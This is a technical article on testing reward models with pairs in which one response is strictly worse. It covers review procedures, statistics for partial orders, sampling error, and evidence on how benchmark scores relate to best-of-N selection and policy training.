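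Testers can look for this kind of giveaway by scoring simple rules on their own pairs, such as "choose the longer response" or "choose the one with more headings". The length rule in *CLM-as-a-Judge* scored 41.8% on pairs from RewardBench 2, so the opposite rule would score about 58% if no lengths tied. A score far from 50% in either direction suggests that something besides the intended flaw separates the two groups. Testers can correct this by adding pairs in which the cue points the other way.

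An edit that a researcher calls meaning-preserving may still change how the two responses compare. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes several ways to reverse a reward model's choice. In one, the researchers added a warning to the better response that it might be harmful or misleading, and a line to the worse response calling it helpful and safe. A false warning is a flaw, so the pair no longer has one clearly better response. In another, GPT-4o rewrote the words that most affected each score until the order of the scores flipped. Its version of some advice about drinking began with "Wow", which changes the tone. A search like this can show that a reward model has a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording reverses the model's choice.

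Stable scores aren't enough, since a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass any such control. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a less extreme case in two models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. Rephrasing or padding a solution moved most scores by less than 0.1 in both models. The difference between them appeared only when the researchers attached solutions to unrelated questions. One model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while the other mostly kept its score high.

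### Rewriting both responses

Comparing an original response with an edited copy mixes the effect of the flaw with the effect of the editing. RATE deals with this by rewriting twice. A language model first adds the feature under study, then rewrites the result to remove it. RATE compares these two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original.

Suppose that the rewriter polishes the prose of response A while inserting a factual error, and that the polish raises the reward model's score by 1.0 while the error lowers it by 0.6.

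| Version | Factual error | Polished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | yes | yes | 5.4 |
| Second rewrite | no | yes | 6.0 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests that the error raises the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct penalty of 0.6, because both have the polish.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite that restored the opening vowel also scored −5.6. Across many reviews, comparing the originals with their first rewrites made an opening vowel look more harmful as the researchers added more spelling mistakes,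 while comparing the two rewrites kept the estimated effect near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice each cost about $60.

On several leading reward models of the time, RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Some of the apparent preference for length came from other differences between the responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the incidental changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Inserted errors could break either condition. A model that adds an error may invent a supporting detail to make the error believable, while a model that removes one may add a correction, such as "the colour doesn't come from the sea". Polish might also raise the score of a correct answer more than that of a wrong one.

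The proof is about an average over many responses, so the two rewrites of any single response may differ in more than the intended flaw. This matters because dominance accuracy counts individual pairs. A tester can use the two rewrites as a pair, but someone still has to check that the second is free of the error and no worse than the first in any other way.

### Reviewers who can reject a pair

Doddapaneni and colleagues read every edit in their benchmark. Such reading can catch spoiled pairs only if reviewers have a way to report them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, instructed reviewers to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. The review form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) allowed ties and had one further option for pairs in which both responses were bad or the reviewer couldn't judge. The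 most important answer here is that each response was better in its own way, and neither paper let reviewers record it.

A workable procedure for dominance pairs has four steps:

1. A program marks every difference between the two texts, counts the words and reruns all the automatic checks on both. It rejects any pair in which the degraded response has lost a flaw.
2. Three reviewers see the responses in random order, without knowing which one has the edit. Before giving a verdict, they write down anything that each response does better. The possible verdicts are "first better", "second better", "equally good", "incomparable" and "can't tell".
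3. The tester then reveals the intended flaw and asks whether the degraded response still has any advantage.
4. If any reviewer names one, the tester discards the pair.

The third step keeps the rule from throwing out pairs with subtle errors. A reviewer who doesn't know the physics might praise response C for its vivid detail about light from the sea, then take that back on learning that the detail is the error. Without this step, the test would lose the errors that are hardest to notice and become too easy. Reviewers give their first answers before they learn which response the tester expects to lose, so the tester can see who changed their mind.

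One objection is enough to discard a pair, because a response with even one real advantage is not strictly worse. A majority vote would discard too few pairs. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 candidate pairs, the supposedly worse response has an unnoticed advantage. Each reviewer independently finds it 60% of the time and wrongly names an advantage in 5% of the 800 sound pairs.

| Rule | Spoiled pairs left | Sound pairs left | Share of remaining pairs that are spoiled |
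|---|---|---|---|
| Discard if two of three reviewers object | 70 | 794 | 8% |
| Discard if any reviewer objects | 13 | 686 | 2% |

The stricter rule discards about 100 more sound pairs, but a tester can replace them by making new edits. Keeping spoiled pairs is worse, because they limit the accuracy a good reward model can reach and nobody can detect them from the final score.

Testers should publish how many pairs they discarded for each flaw, along with the reviewers' reasons. If half the pairs for condescension fail because reviewers found the condescending version friendlier, the remaining half will be unusually blatant, and the definition of the flaw probably needs revising. A tester may repair a pair instead of discarding it, but reviewers who haven't seen the pair before should check the repaired version.

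## Scoring a reward model against a partial order

Once reviewers have approved the pairs, testers can run a reward model on them and count its mistakes. Suppose the model gives the five answers about the sky these scores: A 2.0, B 1.1, C 1.4, D 1.3 and E 0.2. The table lists the six dominance pairs, with the better response first. J stands for jargon, L for exceeding the word limit and F for a factual error.

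| Pair | Extra flaws in the second response | Score difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | J | 0.9 | right |
| A, C | J, F | 0.6 | right |
| A, D | L | 0.7 | right |
| A, E | L, F | 1.8 | right |
| B, C | F | −0.3 | wrong |
| D, E | F | 1.1 | right |

The only mistake is on B and C, where the answer with the added error gets the higher score.

### Which pairs to divide by

Dominance accuracy here is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would average 50%, so Li also defines a centred version, twice the accuracy minus 1, on which guessing averages 0. This reward model scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, since the centred version equals the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the number of dominance pairs.

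Dividing by all ten pairs gives 4/10 instead. The first figure measures how reliably the score falls when a response gets strictly worse. The second measures the share of all pairs where the reward model's ranking agrees with the flaw list, minus the share where it contradicts the list. A perfect reward model could reach only 6/10 on the second figure, because the list doesn't rank the other four pairs. Anyone who reports that figure should also give its maximum.

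Statisticians developed and named these ratios for rankings with ties. The numerator of each is the number of pairs ordered correctly minus the number ordered incorrectly. The formulas only count pairs, so testers can enter incomparable pairs as ties when scoring without the contradictions that false ties cause in training.

| Statistic | What it divides by | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | pairs that both the flaw list and the reward model rank | 4/6 = 0.67 |
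| Somers' D | pairs that the flaw list ranks | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau-a | all pairs | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Kendall's tau-b | √(pairs the list ranks × pairs the reward model ranks) | 4/√60 = 0.52 |

Somers' D also has a reverse form, which divides by the pairs that the reward model ranks and would give 0.40.

Gamma and Somers' D differ when the reward model produces ties. If it rounded its scores to whole numbers, A would get 2, B, C and D would get 1, and E would get 0. B and C would tie, leaving five right pairs and no wrong ones. Gamma would rise to a perfect 1, although rounding would only hide the mistake. Somers' D would be 5/6, because it keeps the tied pair in the denominator. Somers' D is therefore the safer choice for judges that give whole-number scores.

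Changing the flaw list can change dominance accuracy whichever denominator is used. Adding condescension to the list, as in the earlier example, makes B and C incomparable. This removes the only pair the reward model misranked, so dominance accuracy rises from 83% to 100% even though the scores are the same.

### Requiring every pair to be right

Under a stricter test, a reward model passes a prompt only if it produces a compatible ranking, meaning one that orders every dominance pair the way the flaw list does. On the sky prompt, A has to come first, B before C, and D before E. Only 6 of the 120 possible orders of the five responses meet these conditions. This reward model fails because its order, A, C, D, B, E, puts C before B.

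A random order passes 5% of the time (1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2). Treating the six pairs as six coin tosses would give 1.6%, which is too low because some pairs share a response. If A beats B in a random order, A is probably near the top and will probably beat C as well. For the same reason, getting five of the six pairs right on one prompt is weak evidence of skill, since 24 of the 120 orders do at least that well.

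Testers can report the share of prompts on which a reward model makes no mistakes. Suppose a test has 50 prompts with six dominance pairs each, and a reward model gets 15 of the 300 pairs wrong. The share could be anywhere from 70%, if each mistake is on a different prompt, to 94%, if all the mistakes are on three prompts. The share tends to fall as the number of pairs per prompt grows, so it's only useful for comparing reward models on the same test.

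Passing doesn't depend on the four incomparable pairs. The rankings A, B, C, D, E and A, D, E, B, C both fit the partial order, so two reward models can pass while making opposite trade-offs between jargon and length.

Counting compatible rankings is easy here because no response has more than one response directly above it. *Geometry of rank tests* notes that counting them for partial orders in general is #P-complete, which means no efficient method is known. A computer can still count them for the small groups in a reward model test.

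### Adding up the compatible rankings

Unlike these two tests, the Plackett–Luce model uses the size of the score differences. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings, filling the places from the top down. At each place, the probability of choosing a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores for all responses not yet placed.

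*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) defines the probability of a partial order as the sum of the probabilities of all rankings compatible with it. Yamashita and colleagues used this sum to train policies, and testers can compute it from a reward model's scores.

| Compatible ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3.3% |
| A, B, D, C, E | 3.0% |
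| A, B, D, E, C | 0.9% |
| A, D, B, C, E | 3.3% |
| A, D, B, E, C | 1.0% |
| A, D, E, B, C | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **12.2%** |

There is a shortcut for this example. If w is the exponential of each score, the total is

w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D + w_E) × w_B / (w_B + w_C) × w_D / (w_D + w_E) = 0.38 × 0.43 × 0.75 = 0.12

The first factor is the chance that A comes first, the second that B comes before C, and the third that D comes before E. These three events are independent under the Plackett–Luce model. Multiplying the separate Bradley–Terry probabilities of the six pairs would give too low a value, 0.08, because the pairs are not independent.

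If all five scores were equal, the total would be 5%, the same as the chance of passing the all-or-nothing test at random. The reward model's 12% is better but still low. Swapping the scores of B and C, which corrects the only mistake, raises the total only to 16%, because several of the score differences are small.

The total also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the total from 12% to 18%. Multiplying every score by ten lowers the total to 5%, because the reward model then puts almost all the probability on the wrong order of B and C. Testers who compare reward models this way should first fit one multiplier for each model on separate data.

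For larger groups, Yamashita and colleagues avoid listing the rankings. At each place, their program finds the responses that could come next without breaking a dominance pair. It multiplies the probability of each choice by the probability of completing the ranking correctly from there, then adds the results. Because it stores one value for each set of remaining responses, a group of 16 needs at most 65,536 values, although there are about 21 trillion rankings. The denominator of each choice's probability has to include every remaining response, even those that can't come next. Otherwise, A would have a 100% chance of coming first on the sky prompt whatever its score.

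### Older statistics for partly ordered data

Medical statisticians have long had to compare patients when one is better on one measure and worse on another. *Some Poset Statistics* (Rosenbaum, 1991) describes measures of agreement between partially ordered sets (posets) of data. One of them generalises both Wilcoxon's rank-sum statistic, which compares two groups, and Spearman's rank correlation.

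*Rank tests from partially ordered data using importance and MCMC sampling methods* (2016) used compatible rankings to reanalyse Rosenbaum's data on lead absorption in the children of battery factory workers. According to Mao, in *Win Ratio for Partially Ordered Data*, this approach assumes that a hidden total ranking underlies the partial order, and such a ranking may not exist.

That objection matters for reward models because a tester might score one by how well its ranking agrees, on average, with all six compatible rankings. Five of the six put B above E, so the average would favour reward models that do the same. But the flaw list gives no reason to prefer B to E. B comes out ahead only because the method weights every compatible ranking equally.

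U-scores have a similar problem. Wittkowski and colleagues (2004) proposed such scores for measurements on several scales in *Combining several ordinal measures in clinical studies*, and applied them to psoriasis treatment. U-scores are an alternative to weighted sums, which, as Wittkowski explains, require someone to put every measurement on a common scale and then average them. In the simplest version, a response's U-score is the number of responses it dominates minus the number that dominate it. On the sky prompt, A gets 4, B and D get 0, and C and E get −2.

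These scores never reverse a dominance pair, but they put B above E and D above C, just as counting flaws would. They also depend on which other responses are in the group. If the tester sampled a second answer with the same flaws as E, D's score would rise to 1 while B's stayed at 0. U-scores can summarise a group of responses but are a poor reference for judging a reward model. A patent reproduced by USPTO.report keeps more of the information by sorting pairs into superior, inferior, equal and undecided.

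### Undecided pairs in clinical trials

Buyse's 2010 paper, *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem*, compares patients in one group of a trial with patients in the other and classes each pair as a win for the treatment, a loss or undecided. Researchers first rank the outcomes by importance, for example placing death above hospital admission. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) explains that if two patients tie on the first outcome, or the data are too incomplete to separate them, the comparison moves to the next outcome.

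On the sky prompt, this rule would rank all ten pairs, but the reward model's score would depend on who set the priorities. The model agrees with an editor who puts factual errors first, then jargon and length, on 7 of the 10 pairs. It agrees on 8 with the editor who puts length first and on 6 with the one who puts jargon first. On the dominance pairs, it gets 5 out of 6 for all three editors.

Mao drops the priorities and counts a win only when the partial order ranks one patient's outcome above the other's. Incomparable pairs count as ties. In cancer staging, for example, two patients are incomparable if one has a worse primary tumour but the other has more spread. Trial statisticians have several ways of handling such pairs, which testers can borrow by counting a pair the reward model ranks correctly as a win and one it ranks wrongly as a loss.

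| Statistic | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | wins / losses | 5/1 = 5 |
| Net benefit | (wins − losses) / all pairs | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Win odds | (wins + half the undecided pairs) / (losses + half the undecided pairs) | 7/3 = 2.3 |

*Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) gives the first two formulas, and *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) gives the third. The win ratio contains the same information as dominance accuracy, since both ignore undecided pairs. Net benefit is the same as tau-a, and the win odds express it as a ratio. If the test had 400 incomparable pairs instead of four, the win ratio would still be 5, but the win odds would fall to 1.02. The win ratio also can't score a very good reward model that has no losses, because it has no finite value in that case.

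*Rethinking the Win Ratio* shows that a result can depend on which pairs are compared. In one of its examples, a treatment helps four of six patients, yet comparing every treated patient with every untreated one favours no treatment. A reward model's score can similarly depend on how the pairs are weighted. Suppose one prompt has 20 dominance pairs, of which the model gets ten right, and ten other prompts have one pair each, all of which it gets right. Its accuracy is 67% if every pair counts equally and 95% if every prompt does. Testers should choose the weighting before they see the results.

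*Comparing Partial Rankings* (Fagin, Kumar and colleagues, 2006) measures distance instead of agreement between rankings that contain ties. Ties are common when a database sorts records by a field with few distinct values, as *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* describes. The distance between two rankings is one point for every pair they put in opposite orders, plus p points for every pair tied in only one of them.

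Treating the four incomparable pairs as ties gives this reward model a distance of 1 + 4p. When p is ½, the distance is 3, which corresponds to a tau-a of 0.4. When p is 0, the distance is the number of wrong dominance pairs.

Setting p to 0 is a bad way to measure distance in general, because a ranking in which everything ties would be at distance 0 from both the ranking A, B, C, D, E and its reverse, although those two disagree on all ten pairs. It is the right setting for a dominance test, because a flaw list that ranks nothing gives no grounds for faulting a reward model. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018) generalises Kendall's tau to allow both ties and unknown preferences.

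### Sampling error

A reward model that gets 285 of 300 dominance pairs right has an accuracy of 95% on those pairs, but its accuracy on all pairs of the same kind may differ. Wilson's interval is a good way to express the uncertainty when a proportion is close to 0% or 100%. With n pairs, an observed accuracy of p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

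Here that range is 91.9% to 96.9%. The bound Li uses gives a wider range, 87% to 100%, because it has to hold for any true accuracy, and results vary most when the true accuracy is 50%. By Li's calculation, 738 independent pairs are always enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 4,612 are enough for 2 points.

A perfect result also leaves some uncertainty. A reward model that gets 1% of pairs wrong has a 4.9% chance of making no mistakes on 300 independent pairs, so after a perfect score on 300, testers can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs. If the 300 pairs are split equally among ten flaws, each flaw has only 30 pairs, and its limit is about 10%.

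These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt or the same ladder of edits share responses. If the reward model scores one response too low, it may get several pairs wrong. The variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, so 300 pairs carry as much information as 86 independent ones. The interval around an accuracy of 95% widens to about 88–98%.

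Testers rarely know the correlation, so resampling whole prompts is simpler. With 50 prompts, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and includes all of a prompt's pairs each time that prompt is drawn. It computes dominance accuracy, repeats this 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ladders built on the same prompt should stay together, as should prompts that are rewordings of each other. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses the same principle to test whether two groups of people rank things differently. It shuffles whole rankings between the groups because the comparisons within one ranking may depend on each other.

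Resampling fails when a reward model makes no mistakes, because every resample then gives 100% accuracy. In that case, testers can treat each prompt as a single observation. If the model makes no mistakes on 50 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the share of prompts with any mistake is about 6%. None of these methods accounts for wrong labels.

To compare two reward models on the same pairs, testers should look at the pairs that only one of them gets right. Suppose one model gets 285 of 300 independent pairs right and the other gets 276. If only the first is right on 12 pairs and only the second is right on three, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the split is 24 to 15, the total scores are the same, but the probability is about 20%.

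### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired comparison to test whether disturbances such as typing errors systematically lower a reward model's confidence in the better response, even when the ranking stays correct. For scoring models, confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. If typing errors in the prompt reduce the score difference between D and E from 1.1 to 0.4, the reward model still ranks them correctly, but its confidence falls from 75% to 60%.

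For each pair, the method subtracts the confidence after the disturbance from the confidence before it. It then divides the average drop by its standard error to get a test statistic. If the disturbance has no systematic effect, a drop of 15 points should be as likely as a rise of 15 points. The method therefore flips the signs of the differences at random B times and recomputes the statistic each time. If c of the recomputed statistics are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the p-value from being too small when B is small.

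Zang and colleagues also compute an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit the tester chooses. A smaller average drop can give a larger effect size if the drops vary less. For example, drops that average 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 1 point give an effect size of 1, while an average drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives only 0.25. So testers should report the average drop as well.

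Zang and colleagues used ten disturbances. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding a random username or web link. The other five changed the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening them, adding Markdown structure, translating them, or combining translation with added length and structure. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so they adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard version compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, and so on up to 5%.

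They tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench. By their count, 21 models failed on the chat pairs, although their table marks a significant drop for 22. Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had effect sizes of 0.35 for synonyms and 0.44 for translation but no significant drop for any change to the prompt. A synonym or a translation can soften the factual error that separates two responses, so some loss of confidence may be justified. Testers who use this method on dominance pairs need to recheck the altered pairs.

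Drops were smaller on mathematics and code, which Zang and colleagues interpret as greater robustness in objective subjects. Another possible explanation is that many reward models are barely better than guessing on RM-Bench's code pairs, and confidence that is already near 50% has little room to fall.

The researchers then trained two policies with each of ten reward models, five with small drops and five with large ones. They trained one policy normally and the other with disturbed prompts and responses, and GPT-5 compared the two. The larger a reward model's drop, the worse the disturbed policy did against the normal one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to produce a high correlation, and the training prompts came from the same chat set as the test. The experiment measured how well training withstands disturbance, so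 a reward model could do well on it and still produce two equally poor policies.

Dominance tests can use the same sign-flipping method, except that the program should flip the signs of all pairs from the same prompt together, because those pairs aren't independent.

### Results for each flaw

A reward model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on one type of flaw. Suppose 280 of the 300 pairs test jargon or length and 20 test factual errors. A reward model that gets all 280 right but only 5 of the 20 has an accuracy of 95%, yet it scores the response with the error higher three times out of four. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 20 is 11% to 47%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, so even this small sample is strong evidence that the reward model does worse than guessing on factual errors.

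Averaging the flaws equally doesn't solve the problem, because that treats an error as no more important than a little jargon. Averaging over pairs lets the number of pairs for each flaw decide its importance. Testers should therefore publish separate results for each flaw, using the pairs in which it is the only difference. For the sky prompt, the results would look like this:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Right |
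|---|---|---|
| Jargon added | 1 | 1 |
| Over the word limit | 1 | 1 |
| Factual error added | 2 | 1 |
| Two flaws added | 2 | 2 |
| Incomparable | 4 | not scored |

The results should include the number of incomparable pairs so that readers can see how much of the reward model's ranking was not tested. Ties and pairs that reviewers couldn't judge need their own rows.

### Why a large score difference doesn't mean a bad flaw

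Testers should also publish the score differences, since harmless rewording can easily reverse a ranking based on a small difference. Li warns that a few extreme values can distort the average difference, and suggests capping them, using an average that is less sensitive to them, or showing the whole distribution.

The differences depend on each reward model's scale and vary within one model, so they don't measure how bad each flaw is. On the sky prompt, adding the factual error lowers D's score by 1.1 but raises B's by 0.3.

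Dominance pairs make the problem worse because annotators nearly always agree on them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 3.9 means that the better response wins 98% of the time, and a difference of 9.2 means that it wins 99.99% of the time. Telling these rates apart would take a very large number of judgments, so the size of the difference may depend mostly on details such as when training stopped.

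Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how much such small changes can matter for other comparisons. To put their example in terms of the sky prompt, suppose D beats E 98% of the time. If A beats E 98.01% of the time, the formula makes A and D about equal. If A beats E 99.99% of the time, it gives A a 99.5% chance of beating D. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 96%, but their own formula yields 99.5%.)

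A flaw can also produce a large difference just because it is easy to detect. A misspelling in the first line may lower the score more than a wrong drug dose in the middle of a long answer if the reward model detects only the misspelling.

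## Whether the test predicts how a reward model performs in use

If a reward model correctly ranks every pair of a policy's responses where one is strictly worse, best-of-N selection never picks a response when the sample contains a strictly better one, because the better one would score higher.

On the sky prompt (scores A 2.0, B 1.1, C 1.4, D 1.3, E 0.2), the reward model mistakenly ranks C above B, although C adds a factual error. This does no harm if the sample includes A, because A scores highest. If the policy produces only B, C, D and E, the reward model picks C. It picks C when B was available in two of the ten possible samples of three different responses.

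Testers can't rely on this guarantee in practice, because they measure accuracy on constructed pairs, not on the responses a policy will produce, and few reward models get every pair right. None of the studies described below tests dominance pairs on their own, so the evidence on whether a good score leads to better selection or a better policy is indirect.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of them are previously unpublished questions from real users. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The table gives percentage scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average in the paper by Malik and colleagues, and for a general language model used as a judge.

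| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect responses | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | they break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | a wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | they help with a request they should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 |
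| Focus | 495 | they answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | a wrong answer where several are right | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These scores date from 2025, and Skywork's lead may partly reflect training data that resembles the tests, as Land and Bikel's audit suggested. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 93.4% for the chat version of GPT-5, but they split each prompt into easier two-way comparisons and left out Ties, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

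The instruction-following domain comes closest to dominance pairs. A program checks whether each response obeys the rule, and all four responses come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. Malik and colleagues also dropped rules that spoiled the writing, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet, and read every example to confirm that obeying the rule hadn't made the response worse in other ways. They took these steps because nobody can say in advance whether a poor response that obeys the rule beats a good one that breaks it. This was the hardest domain for most of the leading models, and many of them scored below 50%.

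The Ties domain uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0. The order is right, but "red" is 1.5 above "green", while "green" is only 0.5 above "brown". A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward from changing "green" to "red" than from correcting "brown" to "green". A dominance test would miss this because "red" and "green" have the same flaws and so don't form a dominance pair.

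### Selection and training give different results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got so many right that the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower when a stronger model writes the responses.

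They then trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last two columns below use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Trained policy | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's own family | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
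| Same family, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Same family, trained on different kinds of prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, yet the policies trained with them barely improved. The mismatch looks small, because Tulu and Llama Instruct start from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score had a slightly negative correlation with the trained policy's score (about −0.26). Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model itself.

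A dominance test would probably have missed the mismatch too. RM-Bench, whose chat pairs contain inserted errors, also gave those three the highest scores of the 17 reward models.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to give higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. They don't show that this bias caused the poor training results, but the bias is another reason to have one language model write both responses in a pair.

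### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question with artificial preferences, which let them measure exactly how much a flawed reward model costs. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each of the ten then served in turn as the true standard of quality, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they computed

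(gain from optimising for the copy) / (gain from optimising for the true standard),

with both gains measured by the true standard. If optimising for the copy raises true quality by 3 points and optimising for the standard itself raises it by 4, the ratio is 0.75. The shortfall is called policy regret.

More accurate reward models led to less regret. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The artificial reward models differed mainly in random label noise, while real ones also differ in their data and base models, so their performance may be harder to predict.

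Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case, where the reward model's score is true quality plus independent random noise and both follow normal distributions. Their equations simplify to

real share of a rise in score = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)),

with the angle in radians and accuracy measured on random pairs. At 70% accuracy, about 35% of any rise in the score is real improvement. The share is 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy.

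The experiments didn't follow this curve closely. As selection became stronger, true quality held up in some combinations but fell in others with similar accuracy. A consistent blind spot could cause this. If a reward model ignores factual errors, for example, its mistakes aren't random, and strong selection can fill the output with confident errors. This is another reason to report dominance results for each flaw separately.

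Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with regret slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between different random choices of two responses. When Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO. A limit on human comparisons matters less for dominance tests, where a program makes the comparisons.

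The choice of pairs also affected how well the test predicted performance. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs had a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they had a very good response and a middling one, probably because training pushes the policy towards responses near the top of the range. If a test uses a series of responses that each add a flaw, testers who plan to train a policy should therefore pay most attention to the comparison between the flawless response and the one with a single flaw.

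The prompts should also match the intended use. In the best-of-N experiments, regret on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other kinds of prompts.

### Human votes after training

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared test scores with the votes of real users. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with known solutions or automatic checks, each with 32 responses from a single language model, marked correct or incorrect.

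One study used nine popular reward models to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, each reward model scored 16 responses, and the policy learned to prefer the highest-scoring response to another drawn at random. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without generating new ones during training. The study then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside some models without this training, and they received 12,190 votes in six days.

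Five of the nine policies scored above the untrained model, and four scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. The reward model with the most parameters, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced the lowest-scoring policy. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

Simple pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models correctly predicted almost nothing. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject on the same nine policies, so the best correlations are probably too high.

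Accuracy at telling correct responses from incorrect ones predicted Chatbot Arena votes less well than accuracy on human preferences did. This counts against dominance tests, whose labels resemble the correctness labels. However, people on Chatbot Arena also vote for style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, the human-preference measures became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures stayed as predictive as before.

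### Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Results from late 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that the link between benchmark scores and training results is weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters seemed to improve results mainly by making responses longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

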